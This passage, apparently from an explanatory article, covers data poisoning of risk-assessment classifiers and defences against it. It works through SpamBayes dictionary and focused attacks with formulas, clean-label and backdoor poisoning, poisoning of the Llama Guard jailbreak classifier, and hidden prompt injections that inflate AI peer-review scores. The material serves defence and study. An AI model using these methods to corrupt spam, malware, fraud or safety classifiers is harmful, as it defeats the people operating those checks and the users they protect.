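# Data poisoning of AI risk-assessment systems through crafted submissions, and anomaly detection as a defence

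## What a risk-assessment system does with a submission

Data poisoning means placing crafted documents in the data that an AI system learns from or looks up, so that its later outputs change. It is a particular concern for risk-assessment systems, which read a submitted document and return a risk score or risk class. Spam filters, malware scanners and fraud checks on insurance claims are examples. Newer systems screen scientific manuscripts for findings that someone could misuse, or sort reports of harm from AI. The documents come from outsiders, some of whom want a particular verdict. If the system stores submissions and learns from them, a person who submits many crafted documents can change the scores of everyone else's. Operators can look for crafted documents using anomaly detection, which searches for documents unlike the rest of the data. They can also test how a document affects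 the system, limit how much any one source contributes, or have people read submissions.

The first known poisoning attack dates to 2006 and targeted software that writes detection signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and later attacks targeted malware classifiers, network intrusion detection, and health and financial data.

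### From intake to retraining

A hypothetical screening service receives manuscripts and returns a risk score for each. It has 10,000 training documents, each with a label that gives its class, and half are labelled high-risk and half low-risk. The service periodically retrains on what it receives. A submission is any document that an outsider can send in. For this service it is a manuscript, but for others it could be an email, a claim, a file or an incident report.

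The service first converts the submitted file to plain text and records where it came from. It then passes the text to a classifier, a rule learned from labelled examples that assigns new documents to classes. Most classifiers first produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the service holds back any manuscript that scores 0.5 or more and lets the others through. A false positive is a harmless manuscript that the service holds back, and a false negative is a risky one that it lets through. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would reduce false positives but increase false negatives, and lowering it would do the opposite.

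After scoring, the service stores the manuscript and sooner or later attaches a label to it. The label may come from a member of staff who reads the document, from an outside source (antivirus signatures, in the case of malware) or from the system's own score. At the next retraining the newly labelled manuscripts join the original 10,000, and the computer works out the rule again. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write this step as a search for the rule f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

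Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here x is a training document, y is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer on that document. The sum runs over the whole training set. The last term, λρ(f), penalises complicated rules, which discourages a rule that memorises its examples.

Each stored document adds one term to the sum. If an outsider gets 100 crafted manuscripts into the service's training set, the sum grows to 10,100 terms. The poisoned share, meaning the percentage of training documents that are poisoned, is then just under 1%. The formula treats those 100 terms exactly like the honest ones. Barreno and colleagues point out that many learning methods rely on the assumption that training documents and later documents come from the same distribution, which an attacker with some control over either can easily break.

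A system can also use past submissions without retraining on them. Many newer systems replace the purpose-built classifier with a large language model, which takes written instructions together with the document and returns a score. Before the model scores a submission, the system may search a retrieval store, a collection of documents such as earlier cases, for material to add to the model's input. The search usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar texts getting similar numbers. It returns the stored documents whose embeddings are closest to that of the new submission. Vassilev and colleagues note that this appeals to operators because they can change the information the system uses without retraining the model. An outsider whose submissions enter the store can change that information in the same way.

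### Two current systems

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems did harm. Anyone can submit a report to the database, and human editors review the submissions. The tracker's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, reports 1,600 classified incidents.

The tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) calls a language model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the raw reports, lists the harms, and assigns the incident to categories of risk and cause. The second rates the severity of the harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. It receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to misclassifications. Mylius separated the calls for objectivity,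 but the separation also limits the influence of a slanted report, since its wording can affect the severity rating only through what the first call extracts. The tool also stores a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating based on whether the reports gave enough information.

The published checks on the tracker cover accuracy but not manipulation. In spot-checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents may have a severity rating one or two points away from a human reader's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the experts agreed with each other at 0.31 on harm severity and 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on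 the EU levels. With revised instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five classification schemes, but on the same ten incidents that had guided the revision. The experts' low agreement matters more for poisoning, because a small shift in the tracker's ratings would not stand out where two careful readers often differ on severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks readers to treat trends in the data as indicative only, but the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have both drawn on them.

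None of these documents describes retraining on incoming reports or a retrieval store of earlier ones, and none reports an attack. The June update mentions fine-tuning (further training a language model on examples of one task) only as a possible use for a larger set of expert-labelled incidents. Past incidents do influence the written instructions, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative revised those instructions after comparing the models with the experts, but staff chose the incidents for that comparison.

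Screening of manuscripts for misuse risk is at an earlier stage. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched titles and abstracts from bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review, for dual-use content. This is knowledge with a legitimate purpose that someone could also use to cause harm. A keyword filter (names of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms) cut 52,713 preprints to 2,361. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as enhanced virulence or an altered host range. It scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged the 232 papers with a mean score of 3 or more on at least one criterion.

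With a threshold of this kind, one point in one run can decide whether a paper is flagged. Scores of 3, 3 and 2 on a criterion average 2.67 and leave the paper unflagged, but scores of 3, 3 and 3 would flag it. The runs did not always agree. By the conventional standard Sharma and colleagues apply, the scores were stable enough for exploratory conclusions on 8 of the 17 criteria and for firm conclusions on none.

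The screened papers averaged 1.162 across all criteria. The two control groups averaged 0.020 for 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword filter had rejected and 0.001 for 500 random preprints from a server used largely outside biology. This gap is reassuring, but part of it is expected because the rejected papers contained none of the listed terms. The number of false positives among the 232 flags is still unknown because human experts have not checked the pipeline on a large scale.

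The study retrospectively analyses papers already online. It describes a pipeline with fixed instructions and no retraining on what it reads. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword filter has a weakness even without poisoning, because an abstract that conveys risky content without using the filter's keywords never reaches the language model.

### Where a crafted document can act

Wording an abstract to avoid a keyword list is a different attack from corrupting a training set, and it calls for a different defence. The two attacks differ in where the crafted document takes effect.

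Crafted documents in the training set change the rule the system uses to assess submissions. The change takes effect at the next retraining and affects submissions from people unconnected to the attacker. It can last until the operator retrains the system without those documents, so deleting them from storage is not enough.

A crafted document in the retrieval store changes the model's input but not the model itself. It can take effect as soon as the system indexes it, without retraining, but only for submissions whose search retrieves it. Deleting it from the store stops it from affecting later answers.

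A crafted document can also act while the system is scoring it, changing only its own result. This is called evasion. Against language models it often takes the form of prompt injection, which is text in the document that the model follows as an instruction. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid instructions to AI peer reviewers as invisible white text in 100 conference papers. The most effective of their fixed wordings raised the average rating from one model, DeepSeek-Chat, from 7.06 to 9.86 out of 10, and wordings refined over several rounds raised it to 10. Evasion is not data poisoning, because it doesn't affect the scores of later submissions.

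The published descriptions of the incident tracker and the preprint pipeline suggest that outsiders can influence each system only when it reads a single submission. Poisoning threatens the many systems that keep learning while in use. Barreno and colleagues observe that spam filters often train on all available messages. Vassilev and colleagues note that detectors of attacks on industrial control systems often retrain on data from daily operation to keep up with gradual changes in the plant.

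### Names for the attacks

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence describes whether the attacker affects training. A causative attack alters the training data, whereas an exploratory attack exploits mistakes the classifier already makes. The type of security violation depends on the error. An integrity attack lets harmful items in through false negatives, while an availability attack usually keeps legitimate items out through false positives. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks, meant to change the result for chosen documents, to indiscriminate attacks, meant to increase errors in general.

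The axes are independent, so there are eight classes, and the four causative ones are poisoning of the training set. Against the screening service they would look like this:

| | False negatives (integrity) | False positives (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | One risky manuscript, chosen in advance, gets a low score | A rival's harmless manuscript gets a high score |
| Indiscriminate | Risky manuscripts of many kinds get low scores | Harmless manuscripts in general get high scores |

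The best-known attack on spam filters uses crafted messages to make a filter block ordinary email, and it belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. The effects of such an attack are visible, and Barreno and colleagues remark that users who notice the failures may lose confidence and abandon the system. They add that the risks can be even greater if nobody notices.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has a similar structure but uses the terms training-stage and deployment-stage attacks. It keeps availability and integrity as attacker goals and adds privacy compromise and, for generative AI, misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions that an owner has placed on a model's outputs. It divides poisoning through training data into availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger,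 such as an unusual phrase. To use one, an attacker needs to control some of the training documents and also the later document that carries the trigger.

Some familiar terms have changed meaning. Under the 2010 scheme, an attack that makes the service stop one rival's harmless manuscript violates availability, because the error is a false positive. In the NIST taxonomy, availability poisoning typically means indiscriminate damage, so the same attack would count as targeted poisoning, a violation of integrity. It is safer to state which error the attacker wants and for which documents.

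The NIST definition of data poisoning is also narrower than the one given at the start, because it covers only training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify a poisoned retrieval store as indirect prompt injection, in which a third party alters material that a model will later read. The wider definition is more practical for anyone running a risk-assessment system, since a document from one submitter changes the result for another whether it poisons the training data or the retrieval store.

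An outsider who sends manuscripts to the screening service controls part of its training data but has no access to its software or to other people's documents. Whether the outsider can also influence the labels depends on how the service assigns them. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker supplies the documents but someone else labels them. They consider this realistic for malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform and the label then comes from antivirus signatures or other external methods. The screening service would be in the same position if its staff labelled every manuscript. If it took labels from its own scores, or from what senders declare about their work, the attacker would have some influence over the labels too.

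## How mass submissions change a classifier's scores

An attacker can corrupt a classifier without influencing any labels. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They chose it partly because it relied only on machine learning, while some other filters combined a similar learner with other components.

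In their scenario, an organisation filters everyone's email with SpamBayes and retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on the mail its staff have received. The attacker can send email to the organisation and write anything in the body, but has little control over the headers. Every attack email enters the training set labelled as spam. That label is correct, so more careful labelling would not prevent the harm, which comes from the ordinary words the attacker puts in the emails.

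### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every word a score between 0 and 1. A word seen only in legitimate email scores close to 0 and a word seen only in spam scores close to 1. For the hypothetical screening service, spam corresponds to high-risk manuscripts and legitimate email to low-risk ones. The raw score of a word w is:

P(w) = N_H·N_S(w) / (N_H·N_S(w) + N_S·N_H(w))

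N_S and N_H are the numbers of high-risk and low-risk documents in the training set, respectively. N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of documents in each group that contain the word w. A document counts once, however often it repeats the word.

The formula compares two rates. It divides the share of high-risk documents that contain the word by the sum of that share and the share of low-risk documents that contain it. A word that appears in 2% of each class scores 0.5. A word that appears in 3% of high-risk documents and 1% of low-risk ones scores 0.75.

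Raw scores are unreliable for words with little history. A word that had appeared in one high-risk document and nowhere else would score 1. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a default:

f(w) = s/(s + N(w)) · x + N(w)/(s + N(w)) · P(w)

Here x is the score assumed for an unknown word, N(w) is the number of training documents that contain w, and s sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh that assumed score. With s = 1 and x = 0.5, a word seen in one high-risk document scores 0.75 instead of 1. A word seen in 100 high-risk documents and no low-risk ones scores 0.995. The smoothing therefore reduces the effect of words that appear in a few documents by chance, but gives little protection against a word that someone deliberately submits in 100 documents.

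### The effect of 101 documents

The screening service has 5,000 high-risk and 5,000 low-risk training documents. Suppose an outsider gets 101 more manuscripts into the training set, all labelled high-risk and all containing a particular word. The training set grows to 10,101 documents, so the poisoned share is 1%, and N_S rises from 5,000 to 5,101. The change in the word's raw score depends on how common the word already was:

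| Low-risk documents containing the word | High-risk documents containing it before the attack | P(w) before | P(w) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In the first row, the word now appears in 101 of 5,101 high-risk documents, or 1.98%, and in 20 of 5,000 low-risk documents, or 0.4%. Dividing 1.98 by the sum of the two percentages, 2.38, gives 0.83, so the word is now strong evidence that a manuscript is risky, when before it was strong evidence that a manuscript was harmless.

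The scores of rare words change most because the attack adds at most about two percentage points to the share of high-risk documents that contain the word. That increase is large for a word found in 0.4% of low-risk documents but small for one found in 20%. The second and fourth rows show this most clearly, since both words start at 0.50 and differ only in how common they are. A word that appeared in no high-risk documents before the attack ends above 0.50 if fewer than 99 low-risk documents contain it.

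The scores of words missing from the attack documents fall slightly, because N_S has grown while the counts for those words have not. For example, the score of a word found in 100 documents of each class falls from 0.500 to 0.495.

This pattern helps an attacker target a particular victim. Common words appear in everyone's manuscripts, but the name of a laboratory method or a small research group may appear in only a few, and the scores of such rare words are the easiest to change.

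### From word scores to a verdict

A single word does not decide the result. SpamBayes takes up to 150 words from the message, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them using Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling several independent tests. The message score is:

I(E) = (1 + H(E) − S(E)) / 2

H(E) is close to 1 when the chosen words together indicate spam, and S(E) is close to 1 when they indicate legitimate email. H(E) = 1 − χ²(−2 Σ log f(w)), where χ² is the cumulative chi-square distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are words. S(E) has the same form, with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). By default, a message that scores 0.15 or less counts as legitimate, one that scores above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between is "unsure". Nelson and colleagues regard an unsure verdict on legitimate email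 as nearly as harmful as a false positive, because the user must search another folder or do without the filter's help.

For example, the filter might find ten usable words in a harmless manuscript, all like the one in the first row of the table. With the smoothing values used above, each word scores 0.02 before the attack and 0.83 after it. The manuscript's score rises from almost 0 to 0.99, well above the high-risk threshold. If the attack documents had contained only five of the ten words, the manuscript would score about 0.21, enough to move it from low-risk to unsure.

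Nelson and colleagues point out that two properties of this scoring simplify an attacker's task. Raising one word's score does not change another's, and a message's score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Adding a word that might appear in future legitimate email can therefore only help the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about that email would ideally include every possible word, while one who knows its exact text needs only the words in it. The two attacks in the paper correspond to these extremes.

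### The dictionary attack

The first attack is indiscriminate. The attacker fills emails with a very large vocabulary, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary messages of all kinds.

Nelson and colleagues ran their experiments on the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails built around mail from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added attack emails in amounts from 0.1% to 10% of the training set. They compared three vocabularies for the attack emails. The first simulated the ideal attack, in which the emails cover every word. The second was an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words, and the third was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

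When 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training data, the Usenet version of the attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The ideal version quickly caused it to label all legitimate email as spam. The filter's classification of actual spam hardly changed. Nelson and colleagues judged that at 1% poisoning, most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter on.

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary, although it was shorter. The two lists shared about 61,000 words, and much of the difference came from slang and common misspellings that people use in real email but dictionaries leave out.

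The attack emails were so long that a simple length check would expose them, a weakness the paper acknowledges. At 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, and the dictionary version contained 7 times as many. An average Usenet attack email was therefore more than 300 times as long as an average ordinary one.

Nelson and colleagues say that an attacker could adjust the emails to get past checks on size or word distribution, but they did not test such emails. The word-score formula suggests that the adjustment would weaken the attack. If the service limited every manuscript to 900 distinct words, an attacker would need 100 manuscripts to include each of the 90,000 Usenet words once. With 101 manuscripts, a typical word would gain about one high-risk document, instead of the 101 it would gain without the limit,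 and the score of the rare word in the first row of the table would rise from 0 to only 0.05. To compensate, the attacker could send far more manuscripts or use a much smaller vocabulary.

Adjusting the filter's thresholds after an attack worked poorly. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate email but may leave their order intact, so the researchers had the filter choose new thresholds from its own training data. The filter then never classified legitimate messages as spam and marked only a moderate number as unsure. However, even with 1% of the training data poisoned, it also marked almost all the spam as unsure. A second defence in the paper, which tests each email's effect before training on it, caught the dictionary attack but failed against a more selective one.

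### The focused attack

The selective version tries to block a particular message. In the paper's example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid, so he sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competing company, its products and its employees. After retraining, the filter treats those words as signs of spam.

Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and attacked each one separately, starting from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. To simulate partial knowledge, they let the attacker guess each word of the target with a fixed probability. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the words guessed, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. When the attacker knew the most about the target, the attack kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time.

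The paper describes these 300 emails as 16% of the original 5,000 training messages, but they are 6%, or 5.7% of the training set once the attack emails are added. The attack therefore used a smaller share of poisoned emails than the paper states, though still well above the 1% usually quoted from it. With 100 attack emails (2%) and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. The misclassification rates are rough because they are based on only 20 target emails.

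An attacker can succeed by guessing only some of the words, because the scores of the guessed words typically rise a lot while the others fall only slightly. The researchers found this pattern when they plotted the scores of individual words before and after an attack. The ten-word manuscript above shows the same imbalance, since five correct guesses were enough to change its class.

The focused attack also avoids the dictionary attack's main weakness, because its emails need no more vocabulary than the target message and a check on length would not single them out. The damage is harder to notice as well, since other mail still arrives and the recipient may not know that a bid was coming. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) applies the idea to online elections, where an attacker trains a voter's spam filter to suppress messages from the voting system. Attacks that interrupt a voting service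 are usually easy to detect, but this one leaves the service running.

### Classifiers that use embeddings

SpamBayes keeps a separate score for every word, so an attack changes little beyond the words that the attacker included. Many newer classifiers have no such list. They convert the whole document into an embedding and work from those numbers. In the simplest design, a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum:

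score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The x values are the d numbers in the embedding, the w values are weights that the system learns in training, and b is a constant. The system classifies the document as high-risk if the score is above zero. Training on a crafted document labelled high-risk shifts the weights so that its embedding scores higher. Since the same weights apply to every submission, other documents with similar embeddings also score higher, even if they share no distinctive words with the crafted one. Honest low-risk documents on the same subject shift the weights back. Subjects with few honest examples are therefore probably the easiest to affect, much as rare words are in SpamBayes.

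*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of the two designs. The researchers trained linear classifiers on five collections of text, once using word counts and once using embeddings from BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. For each test document, they estimated the fewest training labels someone would have to change to reverse the verdict on it. Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it efficiently for large datasets, so they calculated an upper limit. The table gives the average limit as a percentage of the training set.

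| Texts | Word counts | BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 25.4% | 16.5% |
| Speech (forum posts) | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Essays (student essays) | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Tweet (Twitter posts) | 23.6% | 21.1% |
| Emo | 17.3% | 18.4% |

The embedding version needed fewer changes in four of the five collections. The exception, Emo, is a poor comparison because its two versions had training sets of different sizes. In the other four, the gap is often small and may have little to do with meaning. The embeddings had 768 numbers per document, while the word counts had 300. A linear rule can more easily accommodate an odd example when it has more numbers per document.

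When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels and retrained, the essay classifiers gave the desired verdict only 21% of the time with word counts and 22% with embeddings. These low rates did not extend to tweets, where the success rate was close to 100% with both. A more important limitation is that the experiment changes the labels of existing documents, which an outsider sending manuscripts to the screening service usually cannot do. It therefore does not measure the effect of mass submissions, though it shows that embeddings alone are no protection.

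Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Rapid Poison*, using classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a language model's restrictions. Some developers keep these classifiers current by retraining them on newly discovered jailbreaks, so outsiders influence the training set. According to the paper, Anthropic uses this approach in its safeguards. The researchers simulated the process with Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter safety classifier. As in the 2008 study, the attacker could influence only documents that entered the training set in the high-risk class. The full set had 6,000 documents, half of them harmless user requests.

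When 1% of the training data was poisoned, the retrained classifier flagged up to 100% of harmless requests that had a format, subject or company name chosen by the attacker. When the target was multiple-choice questions, for example, it flagged all of them, including those from a different test. Without poisoning, the rate was about 0%. An attack on user requests in general caused the classifier to flag 88% of them, compared with 36% for the Usenet attack at the same poisoned share, although the two systems are too different for a close comparison.

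Attacks on a chosen subject had less uniform results. Across five subjects, the classifier flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on the target subject and 4.7% on the others. On target questions, the rate was 98% for professional law but only 47% for high-school biology. The attack on econometrics also raised false positives in some other subjects, including machine learning. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overlapping concepts, and one would expect such spillover from a classifier that groups texts by similarity. They explain the main effect as a learned shortcut, in which the classifier associates a surface feature with the unsafe label, essentially the same mistake SpamBayes made with individual words.

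*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that a bias planted in a text classifier could spread to words that none of the poisoned documents contained. The study also suggests that more capable models can be easier to poison. When 1% of the film reviews were poisoned, the attack always worked against BERT and its successor RoBERTa, but never against an LSTM, an older type of neural network.

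The required share still varies considerably between datasets. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested shares from 0.5% to 10% in a backdoor attack. On IMDB film reviews, the backdoor worked almost every time once the share reached 1% or 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, it did not work at all at 0.5% and worked only about 60% of the time at 10%. Accuracy on ordinary documents stayed at around 90% throughout, so an operator who monitored only overall accuracy would have missed this attack, although they would have noticed the 2008 dictionary attack quickly.

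### Campaigns against working systems

Attackers have also tried to poison systems in everyday use. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

These campaigns aimed to cause false negatives, whereas the SpamBayes attacks aimed to cause false positives. They worked by changing labels, since a false report moves a message from the spam side of the training data to the legitimate side. Gmail's classifiers work differently from SpamBayes, but the SpamBayes formula shows how much false reports can change a score. Suppose a word appears in 100 high-risk documents and no low-risk ones, so its raw score is 1. If false reports move 50 of those documents to the low-risk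 class, the score drops to about 0.5 and the word no longer counts as evidence for either class.

Bursztein does not say how many reports each campaign involved or whether any of them changed the filter's verdicts. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so skewing one component would not necessarily have let the spam through. His account is good evidence that organised groups thought poisoning was worth attempting, but it cannot confirm the 1% figure from the laboratory.

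A large web mail provider faced this problem before Gmail did. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues examined four months of its user votes in *Spam or ham?* (2011). Spammers were using hijacked accounts both to send spam and to vote "not spam" on spam as it arrived. The votes caused the provider to mislabel spam as legitimate, which let the spammers' addresses keep sending for longer. The researchers identified 1.1 million accounts that attackers had potentially taken over for this purpose, so an operator cannot assume that each vote comes from a different person.

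The most concrete record of damage comes from Microsoft's antivirus operation. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (2013), Virus Bulletin's summary of a conference talk by Microsoft staff, reports that someone submitted hundreds of crafted clean files containing fragments of the patterns used to detect malware. A day later the automated system was detecting clean files as malicious, which affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours. It is unclear from the summary whether a trained classifier or another form of automation made the mistake. But the attack resembles those studied on SpamBayes, because the crafted files combined harmless content with features the system associated with malware, and the system then flagged other harmless files.

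In their slides for *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) reported thousands of crafted files and suspicious data reports every month. Attackers used some to probe the system for weak points and others to poison its data. They also exploited sample sharing between antivirus companies, which could carry a poisoned file from one company's system to another's.

Other incidents are weaker evidence. Bursztein describes users of the message board 4chan leaving thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. The ratings lowered a public ranking, but there is no indication that they altered a classifier. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) recounts an earlier 4chan campaign, "Operation Google", against Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. In 2016 participants replaced slurs with the names of technology companies, hoping to corrupt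 the models. Such comments can evade a filter immediately, but they would poison the system only if Google later trained on them and the models began scoring the company names as toxic. The account does not report that this happened.

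## What poisoning needs in order to succeed

Crafted submissions cannot change a classifier until it trains on them, and even then they may change very little. SpamBayes became useless to most of its users when 1% of its training data was poisoned, yet some classifiers lose only two or three percentage points of accuracy at about 3%. Much of the difference comes from things an operator can find out, such as where the labels come from, how clearly the two classes differ and how far one document can move the model. The effect also depends on the attacker's knowledge of the system, the retraining schedule and the number of crafted documents, though it does not always depend on their share of the training set.

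### Whose mistake the label is

The attacks on SpamBayes succeeded even though the attack emails were correctly labelled as spam, because the attacker wanted false positives (legitimate email marked as spam) and anyone can write a spam message. An attacker who wants false negatives can sometimes succeed by sending harmless documents that contain a chosen phrase and are correctly labelled low-risk, then using that phrase in a risky document. But if the crafted documents are risky, they help this attacker only if a person or an automated system mislabels them as low-risk.

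In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) tested how much the label matters, using 12,500 Windows programs, about half of them malware. They trained a detector on 40% of the files, treated 20% as a feed of new arrivals, used 20% to train a filter for that feed and kept the last 20% for testing. The simulated attacker could not see the detector and practised on a substitute trained on public data.

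The crafted files were working malware with harmless material added from clean programs. Some additions went into the import address table, which lists the outside functions a Windows program uses, and others were new sections of the file. The researchers labelled the crafted files as clean and added them to the training set. The table shows some of the results. Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches.

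| Additions to each crafted file | Poisoned share | Recall | False positive rate | Threshold | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.597 | 0.9922 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.794 | 0.9918 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.674 | 0.9927 |
| 8 imports and 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.700 | 0.9922 |

Dolejš and colleagues conclude that mislabelling caused the damage, because performance stayed stable when the crafted files carried the correct label. They report this comparison in a single sentence marked "data not shown", so readers cannot check how stable performance was. The wrong labels were also part of the experimental design, so the recall figures describe what happens once a pipeline has mislabelled the files but don't measure how often a working pipeline would mislabel them.

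The last two columns suggest a narrower reading of the damage. Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold. The ROC curve plots one against the other at every threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The area measures only how well the detector ranks files, so it doesn't depend on the threshold.

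In the most damaging attack, the area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918, so the detector still ranked malware above clean files almost as well as before. But its threshold rose from 0.597 to 0.794. As a result, on a test set of roughly 1,250 malicious and 1,250 clean files, it missed about 175 malicious files instead of 66 and wrongly flagged about 12 clean files instead of 40.

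The way the researchers chose the threshold may explain the rise. They tuned the detector to a target false-positive rate of 0.5%. If the tuning data included mislabelled malware, every such file that scored high would count as a false positive, and only a higher threshold would remove it. This would also explain why the smallest alteration did the most damage with the fewest files. Malware with two extra imports still looks like malware, so it scores high despite its clean label. Dolejš and colleagues offer a related explanation, that small changes leave the files closer to the boundary between the classes.

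If the threshold caused most of the loss, an operator could recover much of it without finding any crafted files. The operator would set the threshold using a trusted set, meaning documents with verified content and labels that outsiders cannot change. Resetting the thresholds did not fix SpamBayes, but that experiment derived the new thresholds from the poisoned training data. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate before and after the attack would show how much of the damage comes from the threshold, but the paper does not include this comparison.

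Dolejš and colleagues also tested the filter that screens the feed. It consists of three further detectors, which analyse the distribution of bytes in a file, its text strings and libraries, and its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three classify it the same way, and the pipeline can send the remaining files to staff for manual analysis.

Dolejš and colleagues highlight in their abstract that the filter stopped 95.6% of crafted files. They measured this on files with eight added imports and eight added sections, which had lowered recall by only 1.6 points. Files with two added imports had lowered it by 8.7 points. They describe import changes as highly detectable, but the 95.6% does not measure protection against the most harmful version of the attack.

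The filter's structural detector alone stopped 94.2% of those files, and the other two components added only 1.4 percentage points. The full filter also held back 15.5% of the clean data. At that rate, if the screening service received 1,000 honest manuscripts a month, it would have to read 155 of them by hand or retrain without them.

### Labels that the system gives itself

In the malware experiment, the researchers supplied the wrong labels. A system that uses its own verdicts as training labels produces such labels itself, because every document that evades detection enters the training data mislabelled.

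Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated a poisoning attack on online banking fraud detection in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*. Their attacker has malware on a customer's device, studies the customer's normal payments and then sends a fraudulent transfer in the customer's name. The attacker cannot directly influence the training labels, because the bank's detector assigns them. But if the detector misses the fraud, the transfer enters the training data as a legitimate payment. At the next retraining, the detector may learn to treat similar payments as normal, and the attacker then tries a larger one.

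The attacker reduces the risk of being caught by first testing each transfer on a substitute detector. If the substitute flags it, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, giving up when the amount is too small to be worth stealing. The researchers compared strategies from cautious to greedy, which differ mainly in how quickly the amounts grow between rounds.

One test of the attack used more than a million real transfers from an Italian bank, with synthetic frauds added. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, the attack went unnoticed and took up to €1 million from 30 customers. When the attacker knew less, the bank detected the attack between 55% and 91% of the time. The average loss still ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, because campaigns could run for up to a couple of months.

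These sums overstate what poisoning alone achieved, since they include the first round of frauds, which succeeded by evasion before any retraining. In the simulation, a customer is also protected only after the detector flags a fraud. In practice, some customers would notice a payment they had not made and complain, which would give the bank the correct label. The feedback loop is strongest where nobody outside the system has a reason to check its low-risk ratings. Manuscript screening is probably closer to this than banking, because an author whose risky paper passes has no reason to complain.

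Paladini and colleagues tested a defence that supplies the missing labels in advance. The bank alters some of its own legitimate payments to resemble the frauds an attacker might send, and adds those that the detector misses to the training data, labelled as fraud. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely. In less successful cases, it reduced the average loss by 32% to 96%. It also increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. One type of detector improved little or got worse.

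### Labels from other organisations

An operator that gets its labels elsewhere depends on how carefully others assign them. The US research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One case in it involves VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus companies' products to scan.

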